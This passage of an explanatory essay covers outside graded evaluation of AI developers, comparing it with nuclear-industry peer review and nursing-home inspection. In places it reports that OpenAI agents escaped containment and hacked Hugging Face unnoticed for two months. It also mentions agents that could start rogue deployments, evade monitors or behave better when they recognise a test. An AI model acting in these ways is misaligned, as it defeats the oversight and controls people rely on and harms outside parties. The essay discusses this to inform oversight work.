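# Graded site-visit evaluation of AI developers against qualitative safety standards

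## What a graded site-visit evaluation is

In a graded site-visit evaluation, a team of outsiders visits an organisation to read its records, interview its staff and watch it work. The team then rates what it has found on an ordered scale, such as one from "inadequate" to "outstanding". Inspectors of schools and hospitals work this way, and so does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators evaluate one another's plants. The method exists for requirements that nobody has managed to express as a number. Somebody has to judge, for example, whether a plant has "adequate" safeguards or responds "appropriately" to a warning.

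AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make many promises of this kind, and in 2026 the idea of having outsiders check them on site quickly gained support. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps) had escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI software. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Its rival Anthropic made a similar pledge.

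### Five steps, from a standard to a report

In a hypothetical example, a developer lets thousands of AI agents write and run code on its own computers and has promised to maintain "appropriate" monitoring of them.

That promise is a *qualitative standard*, a requirement that names a quality to achieve and takes judgement to apply. Many such promises appear in a developer's *safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which risks the developer will assess and what it will do about them. Evaluators can also use standards from other sources. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors judge a company against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

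Nobody can observe "appropriateness" directly, but an evaluator can observe what share of the agents' sessions the monitor covers and how long an alert waits before a person opens it. Each of these is an *indicator*, an observable fact that counts as evidence for or against meeting the standard. Evaluators collect indicators during a *site visit*, a period when they work at the developer's premises or inside its systems, with access to staff. Some stay much longer as *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access meant to be close to an employee's. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months.

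Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that Saturday's alerts wait until Monday, and they confirm it from the time stamps. Checking a point against evidence of a different kind, or from a different source, is called *triangulation*. The engineer's remark is now a *finding*, a statement about the developer that the evaluators have the evidence to support. Apollo's terms at OpenAI, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, make triangulation nearly compulsory, because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

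The *grade* is the level on an ordered scale that the evaluators give to the developer as a whole or to one area of its work. The weekend delay might lower the grade for monitoring from "good" to "requires improvement". But if the monitor blocks dangerous actions automatically, and an alert only starts a later review, two days may do no harm and the grade might stay the same. The evaluators have no formula for deciding this, which accounts for much of the method's difficulty.

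The team then writes a report with the grade and the reasons for it. The developer will usually want to keep some of the evidence private. *Redaction* is the removal of information from the published version at the developer's request. Only the evaluators can tell readers how much a redaction matters. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, assessed AI agents inside four developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where the text notes it, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

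Would a different team have given the same grade? *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which different evaluators reach the same grade from the same evidence. A common measure of it is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement among the evaluators' actual grades, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if those same grades were assigned at random. Evaluators who never disagree score 1, those who disagree half as much as expected at random score 0.5, and those who disagree as much as expected at random score 0.

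The two usual ways to raise agreement between evaluators are calibration and moderation. In *calibration*, evaluators train on shared cases until they use the scale in the same way. For example, five evaluators might grade the same file of weekend alerts before any of them visits a developer. In *moderation*, people outside the visiting team review its proposed grade after the visit, so that "good" means the same thing at different developers. Neither guarantees *validity*, the degree to which a grade reflects the safety it is meant to describe. All five evaluators could agree on a high grade for well-kept monitoring logs at a company whose agents have learned to avoid the monitor.

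### What a test of the model leaves open

Most outside evaluation in AI has examined models, not the companies that make them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a typical evaluation, in which evaluators give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to learn what it can do or to catch it misbehaving. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats outside evaluation as extra evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

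Some assessors do more than run tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes reviews in which outsiders check whether a test measures what it should, or trace the reasoning from test results to the claim that a model is safe. When independent tests seemed unlikely to reveal the worst case, OpenAI has had external assessors review its methods and evidence and point out gaps. Such reviews move towards assessing the developer because they examine its reasoning, but they still assess only the argument that a particular model is safe.

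An evaluator has to visit the company to learn whether management acts on warnings. Suppose a safety researcher writes a memo in March reporting that the monitor misses a certain class of actions. A director might read it and order a fix that will take until June, overrule it, or never open it. A test of the model in April would give the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to read dated messages and meeting minutes and ask people what they remember.

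A test can show that a safeguard worked on the day of the test, but not that the developer maintains it. Whether anybody would notice a later failure depends on who is on duty and whether the job belongs to anyone. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that in the Hugging Face affair, the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. A good enough test of the agents might have established beforehand that they were capable of this, but not that OpenAI would go two months without noticing.

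Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the whole organisation. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without leaving the company that built it.

An evaluator could learn a good deal about a safeguard's upkeep without interviewing anyone, by testing it repeatedly and without notice. Brundage and colleagues themselves want continuous automated monitoring for the parts of a system that change fast, and periodic deep assessment for slower things such as governance and safety culture. Repeated testing can answer part of the question about safeguards, but it helps much less with the question about management, because testing a model cannot show whether a director ignores memos. David Robinson, who led the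 writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, argued that people must look past specific rules to the culture of the companies, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. That is one departing employee's judgement, though he had been well placed to form it.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make the results of model tests hold outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Site visits partly share this problem, since staff know when inspectors are in the building.

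### Rules, certificates and scorecards

To check compliance with a precise rule, an evaluator compares a fact with a threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release. It ended up with four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, lists 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs. If 20 days had been a binding rule, anyone could have identified a breach by counting the days. To apply a standard of "adequate time", an evaluator would have to answer harder questions: what SecureBio needed the days for, whether the narrower scope it settled on still covered the main dangers, and who decided on the deadline. The rule is easier to enforce, but it is also easier to satisfy without allowing a useful evaluation,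 for example by granting 20 days with a model that hardly works.

Certification of a management system differs from a graded evaluation in what the assessor concludes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has requirements that include policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Certifiers may well visit and interview, so their evidence can overlap with that of a graded evaluation. But they decide only whether to certify that the company has a system meeting the requirements. Two certified companies may differ widely in how well they handle a real warning, and an outsider can't tell from the certificates which one handles it better.

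Scorecards rank AI companies without visiting them. Stanford CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, assesses OpenAI's disclosures indicator by indicator in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI scored 0 on how it acquires training data, although it had published a general description of its sources. The score measures disclosure, so a company that handled its data carefully but published nothing about it would also score 0. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index, using a questionnaire as well as public documents. In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI lists the outside bodies that tested its o3 model before release. A site visitor would want to ask what OpenAI then did with their results.

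Frontier AI auditing, which Brundage and colleagues propose, comes closest to a graded site-visit evaluation. It covers the whole organisation, uses confidential records and staff interviews, and measures practices against standards. Its four ordered "AI Assurance Levels" describe how far to trust the audit, though a reader could easily mistake them for grades of the developer. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. A developer could therefore get a very poor result from an audit at a high level.

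### What existed at AI developers by December 2026

By then, METR had done the most varied work inside developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's pilot in February and March 2026 gave it access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. This is a grave finding, but it does not rate the companies on a scale.

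METR staff worked on site at OpenAI in the summer. Two of them and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In another exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

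Longer stays came next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo, METR, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access includes source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with researchers and engineers. The terms of each agreement are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December to review selected tests of the models' behaviour, and states that this is not "employee-like" access.

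Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's, speak directly to staff, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. As described, this is the closest of the arrangements to an evaluation of the developer itself, though many of the details were still open when Anthropic announced it in September.

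| | Documents | Interviews | Presence on site | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute index | Public documents and developers' written answers | None; a questionnaire instead | None | Yes, letter grades |
| METR's assessments, 2026 | Selected non-public information; code and documentation at OpenAI | Some technical staff at OpenAI | Short visits to OpenAI, July and August | None |
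| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Varies by assessor; includes training data, test results and safety documentation | Limited, largely to staff whom OpenAI approves | Six weeks (Transluce) to four months (Apollo) | None announced |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Comparable to an employee's access, as planned | Planned | Planned | None announced |

A newer example of the same pattern is METR's study, completed in autumn 2026 with deep access, of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. The study measured speed. A grade could address the separate question of how well Anthropic manages a process moving at that speed.

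As of December 2026, no published evaluation of an AI developer appears to have combined a site visit with a grade. A confidential one may exist. Transluce, for example, will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will see less.

The gap probably has as much to do with standards as with access. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to assess four claims about models, including that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert the controls on them. Evidence can make such a claim more or less believable, but the claim is not a standard of conduct for a company. thezvi complains that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which could supply such a standard. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.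 Evaluators who want to grade a developer must first decide what "adequate" requires of it.

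## How nuclear operators evaluate and grade each other's plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and American nuclear operators then had to work out what good practice requires of a plant. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended strict regulation but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private nonprofit.

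Two public accounts describe INPO's evaluations in some detail. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO wrote the other account in January 2025 for the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which included it in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

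INPO's members control it. Chief executives of member companies sit on its board, and dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. It now has 22 members, down from 27 in 2007, when it contributed to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

### What INPO expects of a plant

INPO judges plants against its *performance objectives and criteria*, written standards for 15 areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and equipment reliability. Each objective is a result that a plant should achieve, and the criteria under it describe what that involves. Operators help write the standards, but INPO makes no allowance for an individual utility's labour agreements or other contracts.

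Many of INPO's standards are qualitative. In a 2005 guideline, INPO said it expected utilities to carry out the intent of its advice but recognised that they might do so in different ways. Evaluators therefore have to understand the purpose of a piece of advice before they can decide whether a plant has followed it. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists.

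Safety culture is probably the hardest standard to assess. The industry defines it as the values and behaviours, modelled by leaders and shared by staff, that make nuclear safety the overriding priority. No single document or measurement can prove that a plant has it, so evaluators look for signs of it throughout their work, starting with the data they read before the visit.

Other standards are narrower and respond to past problems. When INPO learns of a serious event or a harmful trend, it can issue a report with recommendations that every member must act on. Evaluators check at the next visit whether the plant's response worked. In 2019, for example, INPO used such a report to set a standard for eliminating fuel failures caused by loose debris.

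Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal regulations in specific areas, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates performance more broadly, against standards that often exceed those regulations. A plant could therefore comply with every regulation and still receive a mediocre grade from INPO.

### One evaluation, from preparation to follow-up

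Around 2010, INPO evaluated each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. About a third were permanent INPO evaluators, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers from other plants who joined for that one visit. Peers could not evaluate their own employer's plants.

INPO still relies heavily on borrowed staff. It expected members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, when its own workforce was about 375, including people on longer loans. A visiting maintenance manager knows current practice and takes ideas back to his own plant. The weakness is that a peer who writes a harsh report may later have his plant evaluated by staff from the one he criticized. Permanent evaluators have less reason to trade favours, and INPO pays them salaries comparable to the industry's to recruit people who know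 as much as those they evaluate.

The evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent the first two analysing data the plant had sent ahead. It then spent two weeks on site, looking at operations, maintenance and engineering, and at matters that cut across departments, such as how the plant corrects its mistakes.

Evaluators gather much of their evidence by watching people work. They observe operating crews handling emergencies on a simulator and, where practicable, watch refuelling, startups, shutdowns and fire drills. INPO now makes some observations before the main visit, during outages or other busy periods, so that it does not see the plant only in the weeks managers have prepared for.

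After the visit, the team spent a week reviewing its evidence and writing the report. It worked in small groups, some responsible for a single function and others for a question that involved several functions. The team might spend another week reviewing the results with INPO's president. Neither the commission nor INPO describes how the groups sort each day's observations or decide which amount to a finding, which anyone copying the method would need to know.

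At an exit meeting, INPO tells the utility's chief executive the results and discusses the plant's safety culture. Evaluators often add comments that INPO calls subjective and "often intuitive". For example, they might say that a control-room crew seems too deferential to its supervisor, even if they have seen no error result from it. The utility can then look into the matter before it affects the plant, and the team does not have to present a hunch as a finding.

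The plant documents what it will do about each problem, and INPO verifies that the work has been done. A plant that performs poorly gets closer attention and can get help from experts at other utilities. If a member will not cooperate, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

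In 2021, INPO began alternating full evaluations with smaller visits. Plants still host a visit about every two years. The basic team for a smaller visit has four people, and INPO adds more if the plant's performance calls for them.

The full evaluations are *peer reviews* under the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Operators founded WANO in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, to do internationally what INPO was doing in the United States. Its members run about 460 reactors. In a typical review, 18 to 25 experts compare a plant with standards that WANO and INPO publish jointly. INPO also runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include operators in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania and South Africa.

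A plant can get much worse in two years. Before INPO began to monitor plants continuously in 2014, nearly a dozen on average declined within a few years of an evaluation, according to WANO (2017). That is a large number for an industry with fewer than 70 sites. Today each INPO monitor follows about six plants through operating data and conversations with managers, who receive a summary of their plant's performance twice a quarter. If a plant shows signs of decline, the monitor and the managers agree on a plan without waiting for the next visit.

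INPO also evaluates the head offices of utilities every six years, with a follow-up about halfway through. It looks at how executives manage risk, support major changes to plants and oversee plant performance. Evaluators who saw only the plant could miss that a decision at headquarters had caused a problem there.

### The five grades

INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Its account for the NRC states this range twice, though some other descriptions list only four levels. They may omit the fifth because INPO has hardly used it. As of 2011, no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

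INPO does not define the levels in its public account, so readers have to infer their meaning from what happens to the plants that receive them. The Deepwater Horizon commission described these consequences as follows.

| Grade | Share of sites, around 2010 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulates the plant in front of the industry |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | None described |
| 3 | 10 to 15%, together with grade 4 | None described |
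| 4 | See grade 3 | The chief executive must explain the grade to his peers on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down because of significant operational problems |

Because 80 to 90 percent of sites scored 1 or 2, the scale mostly separated excellent plants from good ones and identified a few that lagged. A single number leaves out a lot, so INPO's managers also summarise how the plant is doing in each of 13 areas and forecast how each will change over the next six months. Evaluators also assess whether the plant has habits that would keep its performance high, such as noticing and correcting its own errors.

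INPO does publish definitions for a second scale, which determines how closely it watches a plant. "Monitoring" is for exemplary plants that can find and fix their own weaknesses. "Augmented monitoring" is for plants that perform well but have gaps that call for a detailed improvement plan. "Full monitoring" is for plants that pose a higher risk and generally cannot recover without outside help. These definitions are based on what a plant can do for itself. Evaluators may find that easier to agree on than whether its performance is "good".

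### What gives a grade its force

INPO holds a conference for chief executives every year, usually in November. There, INPO's president meets them privately, without their staff, and reveals every site's grade. Executives whose sites received poor grades typically tell the others how they are responding. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst, which would put some site last even in a year when every plant did well.

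One chief executive said the session gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives have good reason to care, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. A chief executive who hears that a competitor has a grade of 4 may therefore offer to lend it staff.

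Grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Most utilities insure against damage to their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company owned by its policyholders. It charges lower premiums for plants with top grades, though neither public account gives the size of the discount. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. The insurer's access seems to have grown since then. The commission wrote that the insurer could view the grades at INPO's office but received no copies, while INPO wrote in 2025 that its members instruct it to make copies of the evaluation reports available to the insurer.

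The NRC backs this system of peer evaluation with its power to order a plant to close. INPO expects utilities to report their own breaches of federal regulations, but if it learns of an unreported breach, it must make sure the NRC knows.

The commission's main example of INPO's influence is Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984, INPO's evaluators reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and wrote letters setting out its concerns. According to the commission, those concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

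INPO had been warning the company since 1984, but the management changed only after the regulator closed the plant. The commission presents the episode as how INPO gained its influence, yet pressure from peers seems to have worked much better once the company needed the regulator's permission to sell electricity from the plant.

Critics have argued that the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collected their evidence. It quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". More recently, the NRC has announced that it will reduce the size and frequency of some inspections, citing operators' good performance, but will keep two resident inspectors at every plant. If INPO deserves part of the credit for that performance,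 its success has helped justify a reduction in the federal oversight that helps give its grades force.

### Why the public does not see the grades

Members may not distribute INPO's reports outside their own companies. INPO also expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits and not to use its information for competitive advantage.

INPO argues that its evaluators depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who will speak openly only if they trust INPO to use their comments privately and constructively. A supervisor might admit that his crew skips a step in a procedure if he expects help fixing the problem, but he would be less likely to admit it if he expected it to come up in a newspaper or in court. Confidentiality also helps plants learn from each other, because INPO can post a useful lesson on its private website without naming the plant.

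Other chief executives do learn a plant's grade, however, and the insurer can read the evaluation report. Several of the parties with power over a plant therefore know how it is doing, but the people who live near it do not.

Outsiders also have no way to check whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism, and has asked whether the industry's payments compromise INPO's impartiality. INPO reports that the number of plants with low grades has fallen substantially. It also cites fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems, which suggest that plants did improve. But more lenient grading would also reduce the number of low grades, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall is due to each.

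INPO's argument for confidentiality is stronger for the interviews than for the grade, because it could in principle publish a plant's grade without publishing anything an employee said. The best argument against publishing grades is probably that utilities would contest every one, and that managers would discourage staff from volunteering problems that might lead to a public downgrade. Nobody knows how large this effect would be at nuclear plants, since INPO has kept its grades confidential.

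### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

The Deepwater Horizon commission's assessment of whether an organisation like INPO would work for offshore oil is a useful starting point for AI. The commission thought oil companies had the money and the motive for one, but saw obstacles in the number and variety of companies, the pace of technical change and the secrecy of their methods.

INPO's approach suits AI better than oil in one respect, because AI has fewer companies. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four developers, whose chief executives could meet even more easily than those of the nuclear operators. However, INPO covers every company with a licence to run a reactor. Nobody in the United States needs a comparable licence to train an AI model, so a group of leading developers could leave out a newcomer or a foreign rival whose models were just as dangerous.

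AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, which suggests that they saw the incident as a shared problem. But an accident at one developer might also send its customers to another, and a company that stands to gain from a rival's failure has less reason to help prevent it. Nuclear operators were not always close either. The commission quotes Rees's finding that officials remembered each utility before Three Mile Island as an "island unto itself". Much of the solidarity that INPO relies on developed after the accident, so its absence among AI developers today does not show that they can't develop it.

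Nuclear plants use a small number of well-known designs, so an engineer from one plant can quickly understand another. AI developers also train similar kinds of models and face similar problems in monitoring agents, but their methods are trade secrets. Michael Bromwich, then the federal official in charge of offshore drilling, warned that oil companies might resist inspections that could reveal proprietary information to one another. The same objection would apply to an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks reading Anthropic's code. Both companies have so far chosen evaluators from outside the industry. This protects their secrets, but it means doing without peers borrowed from other companies, who supply much of INPO's expertise. Oil executives also wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims, and AI developers might well want the same.

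Practice at AI developers is far less stable than at nuclear plants. Nuclear plants change slowly, and INPO has had more than four decades to refine its criteria, yet it still found that two years between visits was too long. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, which implies that a grade there would go out of date much sooner. Evaluators could monitor developers between visits, as INPO did with plants, but they would also have to revise the standards more often, which would make it harder to compare grades from year to year.

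The largest difference is that AI developers lack a strong regulator. No American agency licenses them or keeps resident inspectors in their offices. The commission insisted that self-policing can supplement but not replace government oversight. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee how falling house prices would hurt them.

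Without a regulator, an INPO for AI could still embarrass a developer in front of its peers, complain to its board or expel it. A developer that thought it was winning a commercial race might accept all three. Confidential grades would also be harder to justify, because the public would have no separate inspector to rely on if the evaluators were too lenient.

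## Turning a loosely worded standard into questions that evidence can answer

Evaluators could have much less to interpret if standards were written precisely. For example, a standard could require that someone open every alert within four hours instead of requiring "appropriate" monitoring. Legal scholars call the precise version a *rule* and the loose one a *standard*, and have long argued over when to use each.

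### What a rule costs and what a standard costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or inspector decides what a standard requires afterwards, so everyone subject to the standard has to predict that decision. A rule therefore tends to cost more to write, while a standard tends to cost more each time someone uses it.

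In simplified form, suppose that writing the rule costs R and writing the standard costs S. Each use of the rule costs r, and each use of the standard costs s. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of uses, n, is large enough:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Millions of drivers use the roads every day, so a numerical speed limit soon justifies the effort of choosing the number, but AI has very few developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of an EU safety code for AI say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the obligations the code covers. Suppose a good rule on monitoring takes 600 more hours to write than a standard and saves evaluators 20 hours a visit. It would take 30 visits to save the extra hours spent writing it. With ten developers and one visit a year to each, that takes three years, and by then the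 developers will probably monitor their agents in some other way.

### What happened in nursing homes

A rule saves effort only if inspectors can apply it as written. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite described inspectors who had too many rules to apply them as written.

In 1987, the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One called for a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements to check, and most had over a thousand including their state's. The Braithwaites at first found it inconceivable that anyone could rate dignity or homeliness consistently, and they were embarrassed to describe the Australian standards to American officials.

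They then tested the standards in about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team separately rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the "homelike environment" standard, they gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes before comparing notes and in 94 percent afterwards. When the researchers added up each home's ratings, the reliability coefficient for the totals was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. The nurses had tended to visit homes with problems, which gave them more chances to disagree with the team.

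American studies found much less agreement. In one, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and recorded 437 deficiencies between them, but only 8 percent appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the requirements the first had cited. Agreement was highest in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where 58 percent of the deficiencies appeared on both teams' lists.

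The Australian percentages count every rating, including those where both sides were satisfied, while the American ones count only problems. Suppose two teams check 500 requirements and each cites 20, of which five are the same. They agree on 470 of the 500 requirements, or 94 percent, but on only five of the 35 that either team cited, or 14 percent. This difference in counting could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the Australian raters agreed about as readily on bad ratings as on good ones. The Braithwaites admit that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their conclusion may be wrong.

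Their explanation is based largely on observing 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors had too many requirements to remember, so they relied on a familiar few and often marked the rest as "met" without considering them. One team found such serious problems with a home's food that it had no time to investigate them properly. It left them for a dietician to examine later and meanwhile reported that the home met every dietary requirement. Inspectors also tended to form a general view of a home and then look for a requirement to cite, so the long list gave them more discretion.

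An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards after a visit. It listed the positives and negatives under each one, went back for more evidence if it had too little, and explained its ratings to the home's managers.

Detailed instructions for gathering evidence caused different problems. If inspectors counted the residents at activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. In New York, an inspector was supposed to judge the treatment of a bedsore from the patient's chart, but watched the treatment itself and saw that the care was inadequate. The study's evaluators recorded this as a departure from the protocol.

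The Australians also asked whether residents liked the food they were getting, which two inspectors can agree on even if they never agree on what counts as nice food. AI evaluators cannot borrow this solution directly, because the people an AI developer's safeguards protect are mostly outside the company and cannot report from experience whether a catastrophe was likely. Evaluators can ask staff whether warnings reach the people who make decisions, but staff may hold back to protect their careers.

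The Australian result is limited evidence for loose wording. Kaplow distinguished how precise a law is in advance from how complicated it is, and the two countries differed in both respects. In an American pilot study, professionals who rated homes on just 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78, which suggests that the number of criteria matters, so a short list of precise rules might also have worked well.

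The Australian inspectors may also have agreed because none of them looked very hard. To check that residents controlled their own money, they asked how the home managed accounts and whether anyone had complaints. A full audit might have uncovered fraud that every inspector had missed. American inspectors who watched staff give out medicines often found error rates of 10 percent or more, a problem that Australian inspectors consistently overlooked. The study also compared inspectors only within the same state, and the Braithwaites suspected from their fieldwork that there was serious inconsistency between states.

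### Three objections to broad standards

A company may not know what a broad standard requires until an evaluator tells it that it has failed. Such complaints helped produce the long American list. A home that failed a broad standard would point to a similar home that had passed, and its trade association would ask for tighter wording. Consumer groups also wanted tighter wording because they thought vague standards could not be enforced.

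Australian nursing home managers seem to have coped with the uncertainty. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92 percent of ratings on average. They gave their ratings soon after an inspection, so some may have been repeating what they had just heard. But 93 percent of the country's directors had also taken a course on the standards. No such course exists for AI developers, so the first ones to be graded would have more reason to complain that the ratings surprised them.

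Favouritism is a second worry. An evaluator who can decide what "appropriate" means can be generous to a company that he admires or hopes to work for. The company also knows better than he does what a safeguard would cost, so he will find it hard to contradict a claim that one is too expensive. Precise rules only partly prevent favouritism. American inspectors had such rules and still adjusted the number and seriousness of their citations according to how hard they thought a home had been trying.

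The third problem is that findings against a loosely worded standard are hard to appeal. A developer can rebut a charge of late filing by producing the email, but it can't rebut a finding that its monitoring is inadequate unless the evaluators explain what they thought adequacy required. When an Australian home appealed against enforcement, the inspectors had to give the review panel their worksheets, which listed the positives and negatives for every standard, so the panel could check their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

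The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses both rules and standards. One chapter requires a developer to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and also requires a "healthy risk culture". A deadline suits reporting because everyone can agree on what a day is and a late report is nearly always worse than a prompt one, but there is no comparable unit for culture. The drafters considered numerical targets, but they included no key performance indicators in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

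### Working through a real clause

The EU published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

Measure 8.3 of that chapter requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that people responsible for managing systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. *Systemic risks* are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Evaluators can turn the measure into answerable questions in six steps.

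They first establish **the purpose of the standard**. Under the code, readers should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for that aim. If a company's staff were cheerful and trusting but never discussed what their models might do, its culture would be healthy in the ordinary sense but would not serve the purpose of Measure 8.3.

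Evaluators should also use the purpose to decide whose behaviour to assess. The second part of the measure covers only people with assigned responsibility for risk, who may be executives, board members or members of operational teams. But an engineer with no such responsibility could be the first to notice a problem. If she does not feel able to report it, the people in charge cannot take a balanced approach to a risk they have never heard of. The evaluators should therefore include staff like her in the assessment.

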